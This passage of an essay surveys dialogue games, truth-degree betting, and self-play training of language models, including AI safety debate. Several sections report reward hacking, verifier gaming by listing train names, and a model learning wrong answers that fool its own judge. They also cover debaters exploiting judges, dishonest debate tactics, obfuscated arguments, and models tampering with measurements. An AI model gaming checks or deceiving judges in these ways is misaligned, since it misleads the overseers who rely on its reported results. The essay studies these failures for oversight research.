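Subtracting these expected costs from 1 gives the truth values of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a claim can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "If A, then B" has the value 1 − (value of A) + (value of B), or 1 if that sum is larger than 1. If p has the value 0.8 and q the value 0.5, "if p, then q" has the value 0.7, which is 1 minus its expected cost. *Re-visiting Giles's Game* (Fermüller, 2022) states the general theorem: if each atomic claim's value is its probability of success, a thesis has the value 1 − x exactly when its expected cost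 under best play is x.

The proponent won "Ann is at home or Ann is not at home" under Lorenzen's classical rules and lost it under the intuitionistic ones. When a bet settles the atomic claims, the proponent has to choose a side before anyone checks, so even the best choice can lose. If Ann is at home on 80% of evenings, the proponent does best to bet that she is, and loses 0.2 on average.

### Wins, payments and a false conditional

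Under Fermüller and Metcalfe's win condition, the proponent wins if the expected loss is zero or less, whatever the actual payments are. Checking this condition requires knowing the failure probabilities. A trainer could instead use the actual payments as the reward, which requires only running the experiments. Single payments are noisy (in the example, it takes roughly 160 plays to measure the average to within 0.1), but reinforcement learning can work with noisy rewards as long as their average is correct.

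The payments also distinguish a slightly risky claim from a hopeless one. Under a strict win condition, "if p, then q" wins when p fails with probability 0.322 and q with probability 0.321, but loses when these probabilities are swapped, even though the swap hardly changes the expected payment.

As in the other games, a poor opponent can make a bad thesis look good, in this game by letting a risky claim pass. Someone other than the model also has to assign the theses. A proponent who opens with an assertion can at best expect to break even against a good opponent, so a model that picked its own theses would learn to assert things like "if p, then p".

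The rule for "if" has a more serious fault for anyone interested in policy. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the street is wet on exactly those days. The proponent asserts "if it rains, the street stays dry". To challenge this, the opponent has to bet on rain, and the proponent then has to bet on a dry street. The opponent's bet fails 70% of the time and the proponent's only 30%, so the opponent would lose 0.4 on average and does better to let the claim pass. The proponent therefore loses nothing by asserting this false claim, the same result as for the true claim "if it rains, the street gets wet".

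The payoff depends only on how often each half of an if-then claim holds, regardless of any connection between them. Claiming "If the city closes its centre to cars, pollution will rise" would cost the proponent almost nothing in a city that is unlikely to close its centre. If the players instead got their money back unless it rained, the proponent would pay on every rainy day. But with that kind of bet, no one could settle the claim about the city until the city closed its centre.

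### Exact degrees for vague claims

Giles later promoted the game as a way to give "tangible meaning" to fuzzy logic, in which vague claims such as "this coat is red" have degrees of truth. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) collects the main objections to such degrees. Rosanna Keefe asks what could determine that a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321, and Michael Tye complains that the approach replaces vagueness with "the most incredible and refined precision".

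Marra thinks the objection mixes a question for mathematical logic with a question about meaning. Logic covers what follows regardless of the degrees, and assigning a particular degree to "VM is tall" requires an additional assumption from outside logic. That is a fair defence of the logic, but a trainer still needs that degree to compute the reward.

For a repeatable experiment, the number is a failure rate that anyone can measure. For "the city centre is congested", the trainer would have to invent an experiment, such as asking a resident picked at random. The players would then be betting on what residents say, and a different question or a different group of residents could move the failure rate from 0.3 to 0.6.

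### Rewards from later observations

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose a related way to train a single reasoning model, with no opponent:

1. The model writes its reasoning as a list of claims, each with a probability.
2. A second model predicts how each claim will turn out, and the first model gets an immediate reward based on that prediction.
3. Once the outcome of a claim is known, a scoring rule rewards or charges the first model for the probability it gave, and the second model trains on the outcome.
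4. If the second model's predictions drift too far from the outcomes, the system relies on them less and checks more claims.

The scoring rule has to be strictly proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a model that says 0.7, 0.25 for one that says 0.9, and 0.30 for one that says 1. Giles's players never state a probability, so they can show how confident they are only by asserting a claim or avoiding it.

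Nobody has built the whole system, but Reddy and Karmakar tested parts of it on computer programs, where running the program settles the claim. In the experiment closest to real use, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps to write Python programs. The reward came either from the programs' tests or from a deliberately simple reward model. In two of the runs they refitted the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the new programs, using either test results or a language model's judgements.

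| Source of the reward | Final score from that source | Final score on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never refitted | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model, refitted to a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model, refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The first row shows clear reward hacking. The test score rose to 0.617, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, and the model ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens. Checking a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage, and real outcomes worked better than a judge's opinion. But these are single runs, and even the model rewarded by the tests finished well below its peak of 0.687, so reward hacking may not explain all of the decline in the other runs.

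#### The predictions that failed

Reddy and Karmakar registered their predictions in advance and reported the failures. Refitting repaired the reward, but the drift measured in step 4 didn't reliably warn that the model was exploiting it, which is the most important failure for a trainer. They predicted a correlation of at least 0.5 between the drift and the actual gap between reward and test score, but it was 0.06 over 15 refits.

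In a larger test on artificial programs, five of ten predictions held, one held in part, three failed, and the tenth had a faulty criterion. One of the failures was a formula for how many more candidate programs an unreliable checker needs to match a perfect one. At realistic numbers, it overstated how many more were needed by a factor of 8 to 24. Another prediction was that increasing selection pressure with a weak checker would make the chosen programs worse, but their quality levelled off instead.

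Tests with Claude models as judges of real code also partly contradicted the predictions. Learning from outcomes did not lead the judge to select better programs, mainly because it already chose a perfect one for 34 of the 40 problems. Showing the judge a record of its past mistakes raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397, while a small correction model trained on the outcomes cut it to 0.146.

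A model told to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge mostly wrote correct code. Yet when Reddy and Karmakar took 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one the judge overrated most, its score was too high by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-play applies the same kind of selection, because training strengthens whatever scored well. Two debaters could therefore learn to exploit a judge without either trying to deceive it.

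### Claims that no observation settles

Measurements can settle the claim that a year after a city closes its centre to cars, the air in the surrounding streets will contain less nitrogen dioxide than before. But people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether the city should close its centre, so measurements can't settle that question.

Other claims are factual, but a bet can't settle them, or can't settle them in time for training. Nobody can observe what the target of sanctions would have done without them. The evidence needed to check a claim about the past may have disappeared. A claim about every future case can be refuted but never conclusively confirmed. A forecast for 2060 may be testable, but not in time to provide a reward for a training run this year.

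A model that can choose its claims has a reason to stick to easy ones. Predicting with probability 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow earns a perfect score under the squared-error rule. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, training on outcomes made predictions sharper instead of vaguer, but the model did not choose what to predict. They also warn that a model might earn its reward by interfering with the measurements, delaying the checks, or making the world easier to predict. A debater that forecasts how an audience will vote can also try to influence the vote.

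### Conversations without a last turn

A jury can decide claims that no experiment can settle. *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016) describes games between speakers who need not share any goals. It treats a conversation as potentially infinite because speakers usually don't know when it will end or who will have the last word. A win condition is then a set of whole conversations. A job candidate may win by mentioning an important theorem once, at any point. In the 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton aimed to keep bringing the debate back to the economy, which no single remark could achieve.

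The jury decides which conversations count as wins for each player. It may be an outside body or the players themselves. Both players can win, or neither. In *Strategic conversations under imperfect information*, Asher and Paul let the jury declare a winner early only if nothing said later could change the result. But real conversations end because "at some point the Jury just stops listening". The players must not know the jury's exact conditions, so that they still plan as if the conversation could continue.

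A trainer could use the hidden ending without the jury. Under Prakken's rule for who is ahead, the player with the last turn can win with an empty "why?". If a program gave the debate a 5% chance of ending after each turn, debates would last 20 turns on average and neither player could save an empty attack for the last turn, although they could still make one on every turn.

### Conditions for a disinterested jury

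*Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) shows how a jury's expectations can decide the result. In its example, reporters asked Cullen Sheehan, a spokesman for Senator Coleman, whether someone else had bought suits for the senator. Sheehan answered that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received, and repeated this in response to nearly every further question.

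One jury begins with no view on whether Sheehan is honest, interprets his repetitions as evasion, and gradually concludes that he is hiding something. A second jury begins almost certain that he is honest and hears each repetition as an indirect answer, which makes it even more certain. Both update their beliefs by the standard rules of probability, but they end up further apart because each jury's opinion of Sheehan affects what it takes him to mean. A longer conversation would therefore not bring them together.

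Asher and Paul then set out what a disinterested jury requires:

- If the two players swapped every line they spoke, the verdict would swap too.
- The jury's initial beliefs about the two players are symmetrical.
- The jury considers only the evidence and whether each account is consistent, coherent and able to explain and predict the facts. It ignores insults and other remarks about the speaker that have no bearing on these.

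A trainer can test a model judge for the first condition by swapping the names in a transcript. But the test is weak, because a judge that favours the second speaker could still pass by favouring whoever speaks second after the swap. De Wynter and Yuan found that model judges named the second speaker the winner too often. A judge that always prefers the longer or more eloquent speech can also meet the first two conditions. The third condition rules out all of these habits, but checking it requires someone who can already tell good evidence from bad.

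Even a disinterested jury is not enough to establish the truth because, as Asher and Paul point out, an account may contain a fatal flaw that neither the opponent nor the jury notices. They therefore also assume an opponent skilled enough to find such flaws eventually. In self-play, that skill depends on how well training has gone. They prove that two players with access to all the facts will come to agree if both seek the truth and revise their beliefs as the evidence requires. But a reward of +1 for winning gives the players no incentive to seek the truth.

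### The judge returns

Formally, a jury is a set of winning conversations for each player, which makes it as exact as any other win condition. But nobody can write those sets down for an argument about cars in the city centre, so a person or a model has to decide who won. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) calls games of this kind "verdict games" and gives the courtroom trial as an example.

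The outcome of a trial can also depend on who is judging. A lawyer asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. Working from the same transcript, the lower court treated this as a denial that he had had one himself and found against him, but the US Supreme Court held him only to his literal words and found for him.

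Asher and colleagues did write down a formula for how a jury scores each turn. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, give it as

score = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × winning potential

The first two terms are 1 or −1, consistency is 1 or 0, and credibility is a probability. A program might be able to estimate the first three. But Zheng and colleagues found no direct way to measure a speaker's credibility, and working out the winning potential would require knowing every way the conversation could continue. They replaced these terms with human ratings of courtroom cross-examinations. When they asked language models to make the same assessments, larger models agreed more with the human raters, but models trained to reason often did worse.

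The formula would also be a strange reward, because a player with nothing relevant to say would learn to contradict itself. An irrelevant turn gets a negative score if it contradicts nothing, but zero if it contradicts the speaker's earlier statements.

Bets could settle the claims that observations can check, and a jury could decide the rest. The players would then have a reason to word their claims according to whether observations or the jury will settle them. A player who has to defend the closure but expects pollution to rise after it would avoid predicting a fall in nitrogen dioxide and say instead that the city will become "more liveable", which only the jury can decide.

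## Language model self-play when a program decides the winner

When a program decides every play, the players have no jury to tailor their wording to. Researchers have trained language models on several games of this kind. In all of them except theorem proving, nobody defends a thesis, so a win can build skill but cannot establish that anything is true.

### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender may guess the word at any time, winning if right and losing if wrong. If nobody has won by the turn limit, the game is a draw. A program decides the winner by searching the defender's lines for the word.

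Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on this game. The models did not reliably follow the rules, so the researchers first trained them to imitate GPT-4's play. Three rounds of self-play followed, using words from a list of 50,000. Each round trained the model only on the winner's moves.

The smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, averaged 49.2 on eight tests before training, 50.2 after imitating GPT-4, and 52.6 after self-play. The self-play stage also included ordinary instruction data. A control model that imitated GPT-4 and then trained on only that data reached 51.2, so the gain from self-play itself was about 1.4 points. The same comparison for Baichuan-2-13B shows a gain of about one point. After self-play on two guessing games without an adversary, LLaMA scored slightly below its starting score.

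An attacker can win this game by telling the defender falsehoods, because the program only checks for one word. Cheng and colleagues warn that models may learn to cheat and bluff, but they did not study whether theirs had.

### From three games to 336

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, skipped the imitation stage. Their models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and a simple trading game against themselves for 400 training steps, with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 plays of the same games by a larger model.

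| Model | Before | Imitation only | Self-play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for all five models, but the gain varied widely between models. The gain did not depend much on the choice of games, since Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 with Kuhn poker alone.

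Poker may help with mathematics because habits of reasoning carry over from the games. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 plays and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of the plays and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the plays but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it.

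The results also depended on the opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found moves that this opponent could not counter. In self-play the win rate stayed just above 50%, because the opponent kept improving.

The most striking failure came from the update formula rather than the win condition, which was exact throughout. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline b for each game and each seat. When the researchers left it out, the models' reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their test scores fell from 44% to 40%.

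People wrote SPIRAL's three games by hand. In GameSmith, Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 more, and variants brought the total to 336. Because the model could write a faulty scoring rule, the researchers did not let it change the code that assigns rewards and hides information. It supplied only such things as the rules for which moves are legal and who has won. A second model from a different family then programmed the same game from its description, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. A check like this might have exposed the mismatch between formula and program in the jar puzzle.

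Most of GameSmith's gain came from imitating a larger model's plays, so the controls for that stage matter most. With the same teacher and the same amount of text, Qwen3-4B-Base reached the following averages on 13 tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| New games, moves without the reasoning | 28.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
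| New games | 62.5 |

The benefit evidently comes from the reasoning around the moves. The new games have only a small advantage over ordinary problems, and one of the four models, Mistral-Nemo, did clearly better with ordinary problems (53.7 against 47.9). Unlike the games, however, ordinary problems require known answers.

Self-play with a new baseline that pools information across games then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. SPIRAL's baseline needs many plays of each variant, and with hundreds of variants, self-play using that baseline lowered the scores of two of the four models.

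All these gains are in skill, and researchers measured them afterwards with answer keys. Formal dialogue games could also be used to improve skill. None of the three projects tried this, but it seems worthwhile, since GameSmith's self-play stage helped Qwen3-4B-Base most on logical deduction. A mistranslated thesis would also do less harm in this kind of training than in other uses, because the players would still be practising on a well-defined formula and nobody would rely on the result to decide whether the original sentence was true.

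### When a win proves the claim

In self-play for theorem proving, one model (the conjecturer) writes a mathematical statement in Lean, another (the prover) tries to prove it, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof establishes the statement as written, even if the prover is weak or its opponent missed something. The Lean statement could still differ in meaning from its English version.

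A failed proof attempt does not show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove, and the conjecturer gets no reward in either case. In Lorenzen's game, by contrast, a winning strategy for the opponent shows that the statement is not valid.

The conjecturer keeps supplying the new theses that self-play needs. A natural reward favours statements that the prover can prove only occasionally. Over a long run, though, the conjecturer learns to reach that level of difficulty by making statements complicated.

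Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, added a third role to prevent this. Their method, SGS, starts from 3,323 target theorems. For each target that the prover has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes an easier, related statement, and the prover makes eight attempts at everything. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how cleanly worded each new statement is. The conjecturer's reward is

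(1 − s) × g

where s is the share of attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A statement that the prover proves in two of eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.5, therefore earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

Without the Guide, the share of statements with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, and the conclusions became long and convoluted. With the Guide, the share stayed close to that of the target theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimate that SGS would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. SGS passed that method's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the model, which has 7 billion parameters, had proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion could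 prove in four attempts each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target while training on them.

The Guide is a judge, and the researchers tuned its instructions by reading generated problems and telling it to mark down the flaws they saw. But it has much less power than the judge of an argument. If the Guide wrongly gives a useless theorem a high score, the prover spends time on it, but no false statement gets proved.

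*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the measure of difficulty with an estimate of how useful a statement is for training. Training on a proof would adjust the prover in some direction. The conjecturer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the directions for the new statement's proof and a reference proof. It is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the Lean experiments, the reference was the prover's own proof of an earlier theorem, which the conjecturer could see. The conjecturer soon learned to copy that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies, many of them identical except for variable names. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 minus the overlap in wording, and the rate of copying fell below 0.5%. With this change, the system proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 rounds with a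 reward for difficulty alone, and used 40% less computing time. By round 150, the totals were 2,031 with the novelty factor and 2,010 without it, from one run each, so the gain was mainly in speed.

#### When the provable set grows

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which such a loop keeps widening what the prover can prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network. A link joins two theorems if any prover of the relevant kind has a similar chance of proving either. Each round has three steps:

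1. The conjecturer moves from a theorem with a known proof to a random neighbour.
2. The prover already has a fair chance of proving the neighbour, so it finds a proof by trying repeatedly.
3. The prover trains on the new proofs, after which it can reliably prove all but a fraction ε of theorems like these.

The network must also be well connected. Take any finite set of theorems and add up the links at each one. At least a share 1/κ of that total must lead out of the set, for some fixed κ. The number of theorems that the prover can reliably prove after t rounds is then, with high probability, at least a constant times

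((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

For κ = 2, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round when ε = 0.05 and stops growing if ε reaches 0.125. In a long chain of theorems, where each has only two neighbours, the condition fails for every κ because just two links lead out of any stretch of the chain. κ seems hard to measure for real mathematics, so the theorem is more useful for showing what could go wrong than for predicting a training run.

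A growing number of theorems can also be worthless, since a prover could add endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of the prover's known theorems, and propose a conjecturer designed to spread out its conjectures.

They call the two roles "asymmetric but cooperative". The conjecturer never challenges a step in a proof or looks for a counterexample, and it gets no reward if the prover always fails. It is closer to a teacher setting exercises than to the opponent in a dialogue. Lean fills the opponent's role by rejecting any step that lacks a justification, as one would expect from Dutilh Novaes's account of the absorbed skeptic.

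### Passing an exact check without finding the rule

Exact checking guarantees only that the winner met the condition as written. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains the difference. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested whether the answer gave the right direction for every train in the problem.

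Some models listed the trains that go east. Others wrote the list as a rule that named individual cars, such as "a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 1_1", and so on. The checker correctly accepted these answers, because they imply the right directions. But they don't explain why a train goes east, and they couldn't be used to predict the direction of a new train.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, left their properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 problems, and GPT-5 nano used it on 368. GPT-5 mini used it on more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and on none at its lowest. Models that had not trained with checkable rewards never used it, but neither did two Olmo 3 models that had. The researchers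 also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renaming check. Around step 250, the first copy's reward began to diverge from its score on the renaming check, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the second copy.

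The renaming check works because the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. A model could still list each eastbound train's full combination of colours, lengths and loads. That list would pass the check if no westbound train shared one of those combinations, although it is hardly more of a rule than a list of names. The designer of a dialogue game has the same problem, because a player can ignore any unstated expectation about good argument and still win.

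### A model as its own judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic problems without using a program to check its answers. Correct answers exist for these problems, but the training never used them. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou separately compared the final answers with the answer key, but did not give the results to the model or use them in training.

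Zhou also told the model to answer in a fixed format without extended reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the share of answers that the model accepted on the full test set of 1,319 questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct went from 0.21 to 0.20.

The answers had become more persuasive to the judge. On a sample of 128 questions, Zhou found that the original judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 0.65 before training to 0.89 after it. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong. The reward was at fault, because the same training method raised accuracy by 0.03 and did not inflate the judge's verdicts when Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead.

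A short calculation shows when this danger is greatest. If a is the accuracy, and the judge accepts a share c of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

pass rate = a·c + (1 − a)·w

The pass rate can therefore exceed the accuracy by at most 1 − a, which is about 0.8 here, and the actual gap was 0.74. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they got 76% to 88% of the answers right and the gap shrank to about 0.1. A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers that could pass. But self-play is meant to improve a model beyond its current ability, and its accuracy will be low on problems at that level.

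#### Repairs that failed, and one that worked

Zhou tried several other judges on the answers of the trained model.

| Judge | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The same model | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92% |
| A larger Qwen model (14B) | 77% |
| The first three, all of which must accept | 55% |
| The same model, told to recompute the answer* | 72% |
| The same model, made to write its own answer first* | 1% |

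(*On the sample of 128 questions.)

Using the three judges together as the training reward made things worse. The model learned to satisfy all three, and they jointly accepted 73% of its wrong answers. The 14B judge, which was not used in the reward, also accepted its wrong answers more often than before.

The last two rows differ by a small change in the instructions. A judge told to recompute still tends to agree with the answer it is shown. If it has to write "My answer" and a number before comparing, it usually gets the number right and then detects the difference, even though the other answer is visible throughout.

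Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the answer and accepts the answer only if it exactly matches the judge's own. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward stopped the model from learning to deceive the judge, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The result holds for more than one family of models. With Gemma-3-12B as both player and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the stricter reward prevented this in all three runs where Zhou tried it. The other two ordinary runs showed no such rise, so a single run without this problem is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

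The repair requires a judge that can solve the problem on its own, as Qwen3-4B could 93% of the time. Zhou tested programming problems without training, by selecting the judge's favourite of 16 answers. Writing its own solution first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. The repair also requires an answer that a program can match exactly. If a judge answered "yes" before reading an argument about closing the city centre to cars, rewarding the players for matching that answer would only teach them to guess the judge's opinion.

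Nobody argued against the answers in Zhou's experiment. In debate, a second model can point out an error to the judge, but Zhou treats debate as a separate mechanism that these results do not test.

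## AI safety debate: a formula game that ends with a judge

AI safety debate gives a second model a reason to expose errors that a judge alone would miss. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train models by self-play on questions too hard for the judge. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge reads the debate and names the winner. The reward is zero-sum.

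Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that Bali won't work because the passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of argument and discuss nothing else about the two places. If the first debater now switches to Hawaii, they lose, because switching means giving up Alaska.

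The proposal assumes that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theoretical argument for this assumption is based on a game played on formulas, in which a program can determine the winner.

### Filling in the values of a formula

If the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q, the problems that debate can solve depend on the number of turns.

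| Turns | What best play determines | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether H(q) | P, which a program can solve in polynomial time |
| 1 | Whether there is an x such that H(q, x) | NP, where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| 2 | Whether there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level higher |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | The same, with "there is" and "for every" alternating | PSPACE |

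Irving and colleagues point out that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge H with which best play gives the right answer. This holds because any such problem can be written as a quantified formula, and the players' moves set the values of its variables.

Here is an example with three variables, each true or false. The thesis is that there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that

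(x or not y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

1. The proponent sets x to true.
2. The opponent sets y to true.
3. The proponent sets z to false.
4. The judge puts the three values into the formula. The first bracket holds because x is true, the second because y is true, and the third because z is false. The proponent wins.

If the opponent sets y to false instead, the proponent wins by setting z to true, so the proponent has a winning strategy and the thesis is true. The order of the turns matters because if the proponent had to set z before the opponent set y, the opponent could copy the value of z and win.

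Three variables have only eight combinations of values, so a judge could check them all. With 300 variables there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, but the judge still checks only one.

This can work for a question that someone might actually ask, such as how many primes there are below 16. Suppose the proponent claims there are seven, when there are six. In each round, the proponent splits the range in half and states a count for each half, and the opponent picks the half with the false count.

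| Claim | Proponent's split | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 contains 7 primes | 0 to 7 contains 4, 8 to 15 contains 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 contains 3 | 8 to 11 contains 1, 12 to 15 contains 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 contains 2 | 12 to 13 contains 1, 14 to 15 contains 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 contains 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that the counts add up and that 15 is not prime, and the proponent loses. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take only 100 rounds. But the opponent has to work out which half contains the false count, and that could take an enormous amount of computation. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

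### The judge in place of the model

AI safety debate is Hintikka's evaluation game, except that a judge settles the last claim instead of a given logical model. If the judge is a program such as H, the two games differ only in name, because the program's verdicts amount to a table of facts. If the judge is a person, the table consists of that person's answers to every question that could end a game. A winning strategy then shows that the thesis is true according to those answers.

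A single wrong verdict from the judge can reverse the result. Suppose the judge in the three-variable example wrongly rejects the combination that won the play above, with x and y true and z false. The opponent can then win by setting y to true, whatever the proponent does, even though the thesis is true. Two of the eight verdicts have this effect if the judge gets them wrong. Random mistakes by a translator only weaken the average reward, as shown earlier, but debaters choose which question the judge sees, so they can steer every play towards the same mistake.

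Irving and colleagues saw something like this in their one experiment. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each named a digit. They then took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify, and the judge chose between the two digits. One debater always had to defend the true digit and the other a false one, so the experiment used the correct answers to assign the sides. An untrained search program played both sides.

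| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change its digit | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped a good deal, mostly when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9, while the judge's mistakes on random pixels were more scattered. For instance, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. The rules probably caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

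### Debaters who write their own breakdown

In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into parts themselves, in ordinary language, whereas in the logical games the claim's form determines its parts. The debaters then expand only the part in dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the method is meant for arguments that a person could follow one step at a time but that are too long for a model to write out.

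Suppose the thesis is that closing the city centre to cars would improve residents' health. The proponent might offer three subclaims:

1. The closure would cut pollution in the centre.
2. Traffic in the surrounding streets would not rise enough to cancel this out.
3. If both of these are true, residents' health would improve.

The opponent picks the second, and the proponent breaks it down again. After a few rounds, they may be arguing about whether a counter on a particular street recorded fewer cars during the trial closure than a year earlier, which the judge can look up. The third subclaim serves the same purpose as the rule for "if" in a formal game. The opponent can challenge it like any other, so the players can argue about whether the breakdown is fair. The players don't have to translate the thesis into a formula, but a program can't check the breakdown for them.

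In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems that confuse most people. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a precise answer | Debaters list claims and objections, and the next round deals with one of them |
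| Making true claims that are misleading together | The other debater can challenge the step from the claims to the answer |
| Changing the meaning of an ambiguous word | The other debater can question a saved copy of the speaker |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | A scoring rule replaces win or loss |

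The third change, cross-examination, deals with a problem that also affected "sanctions rarely work". A debater could argue that sanctions worked in 35 of 100 cases, and that whenever sanctions work, the target meets every demand. The first claim needs "worked" to include partial concessions and the second needs it to exclude them. A saved copy of the debater doesn't know which claim the other side will attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. An ordinary commitment store would record only the word "worked", whereas cross-examination also reveals what the debater meant by it. (It is also easier with models than with people, since nobody can save a copy of a person.)

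### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found one tactic they could not prevent, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can often build an argument containing an error that neither side can locate.

In Hintikka's game, the proponent could pass off the 600-digit product of two primes as prime because the opponent could not find a factor. In a debate, both players may know that the thesis is false, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. The proponent divides all the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which. The proponent then divides the chosen range into ten, and the opponent guesses again. If all the ranges are equally likely,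 the opponent guesses right five times in a row in about one of every 100,000 debates.

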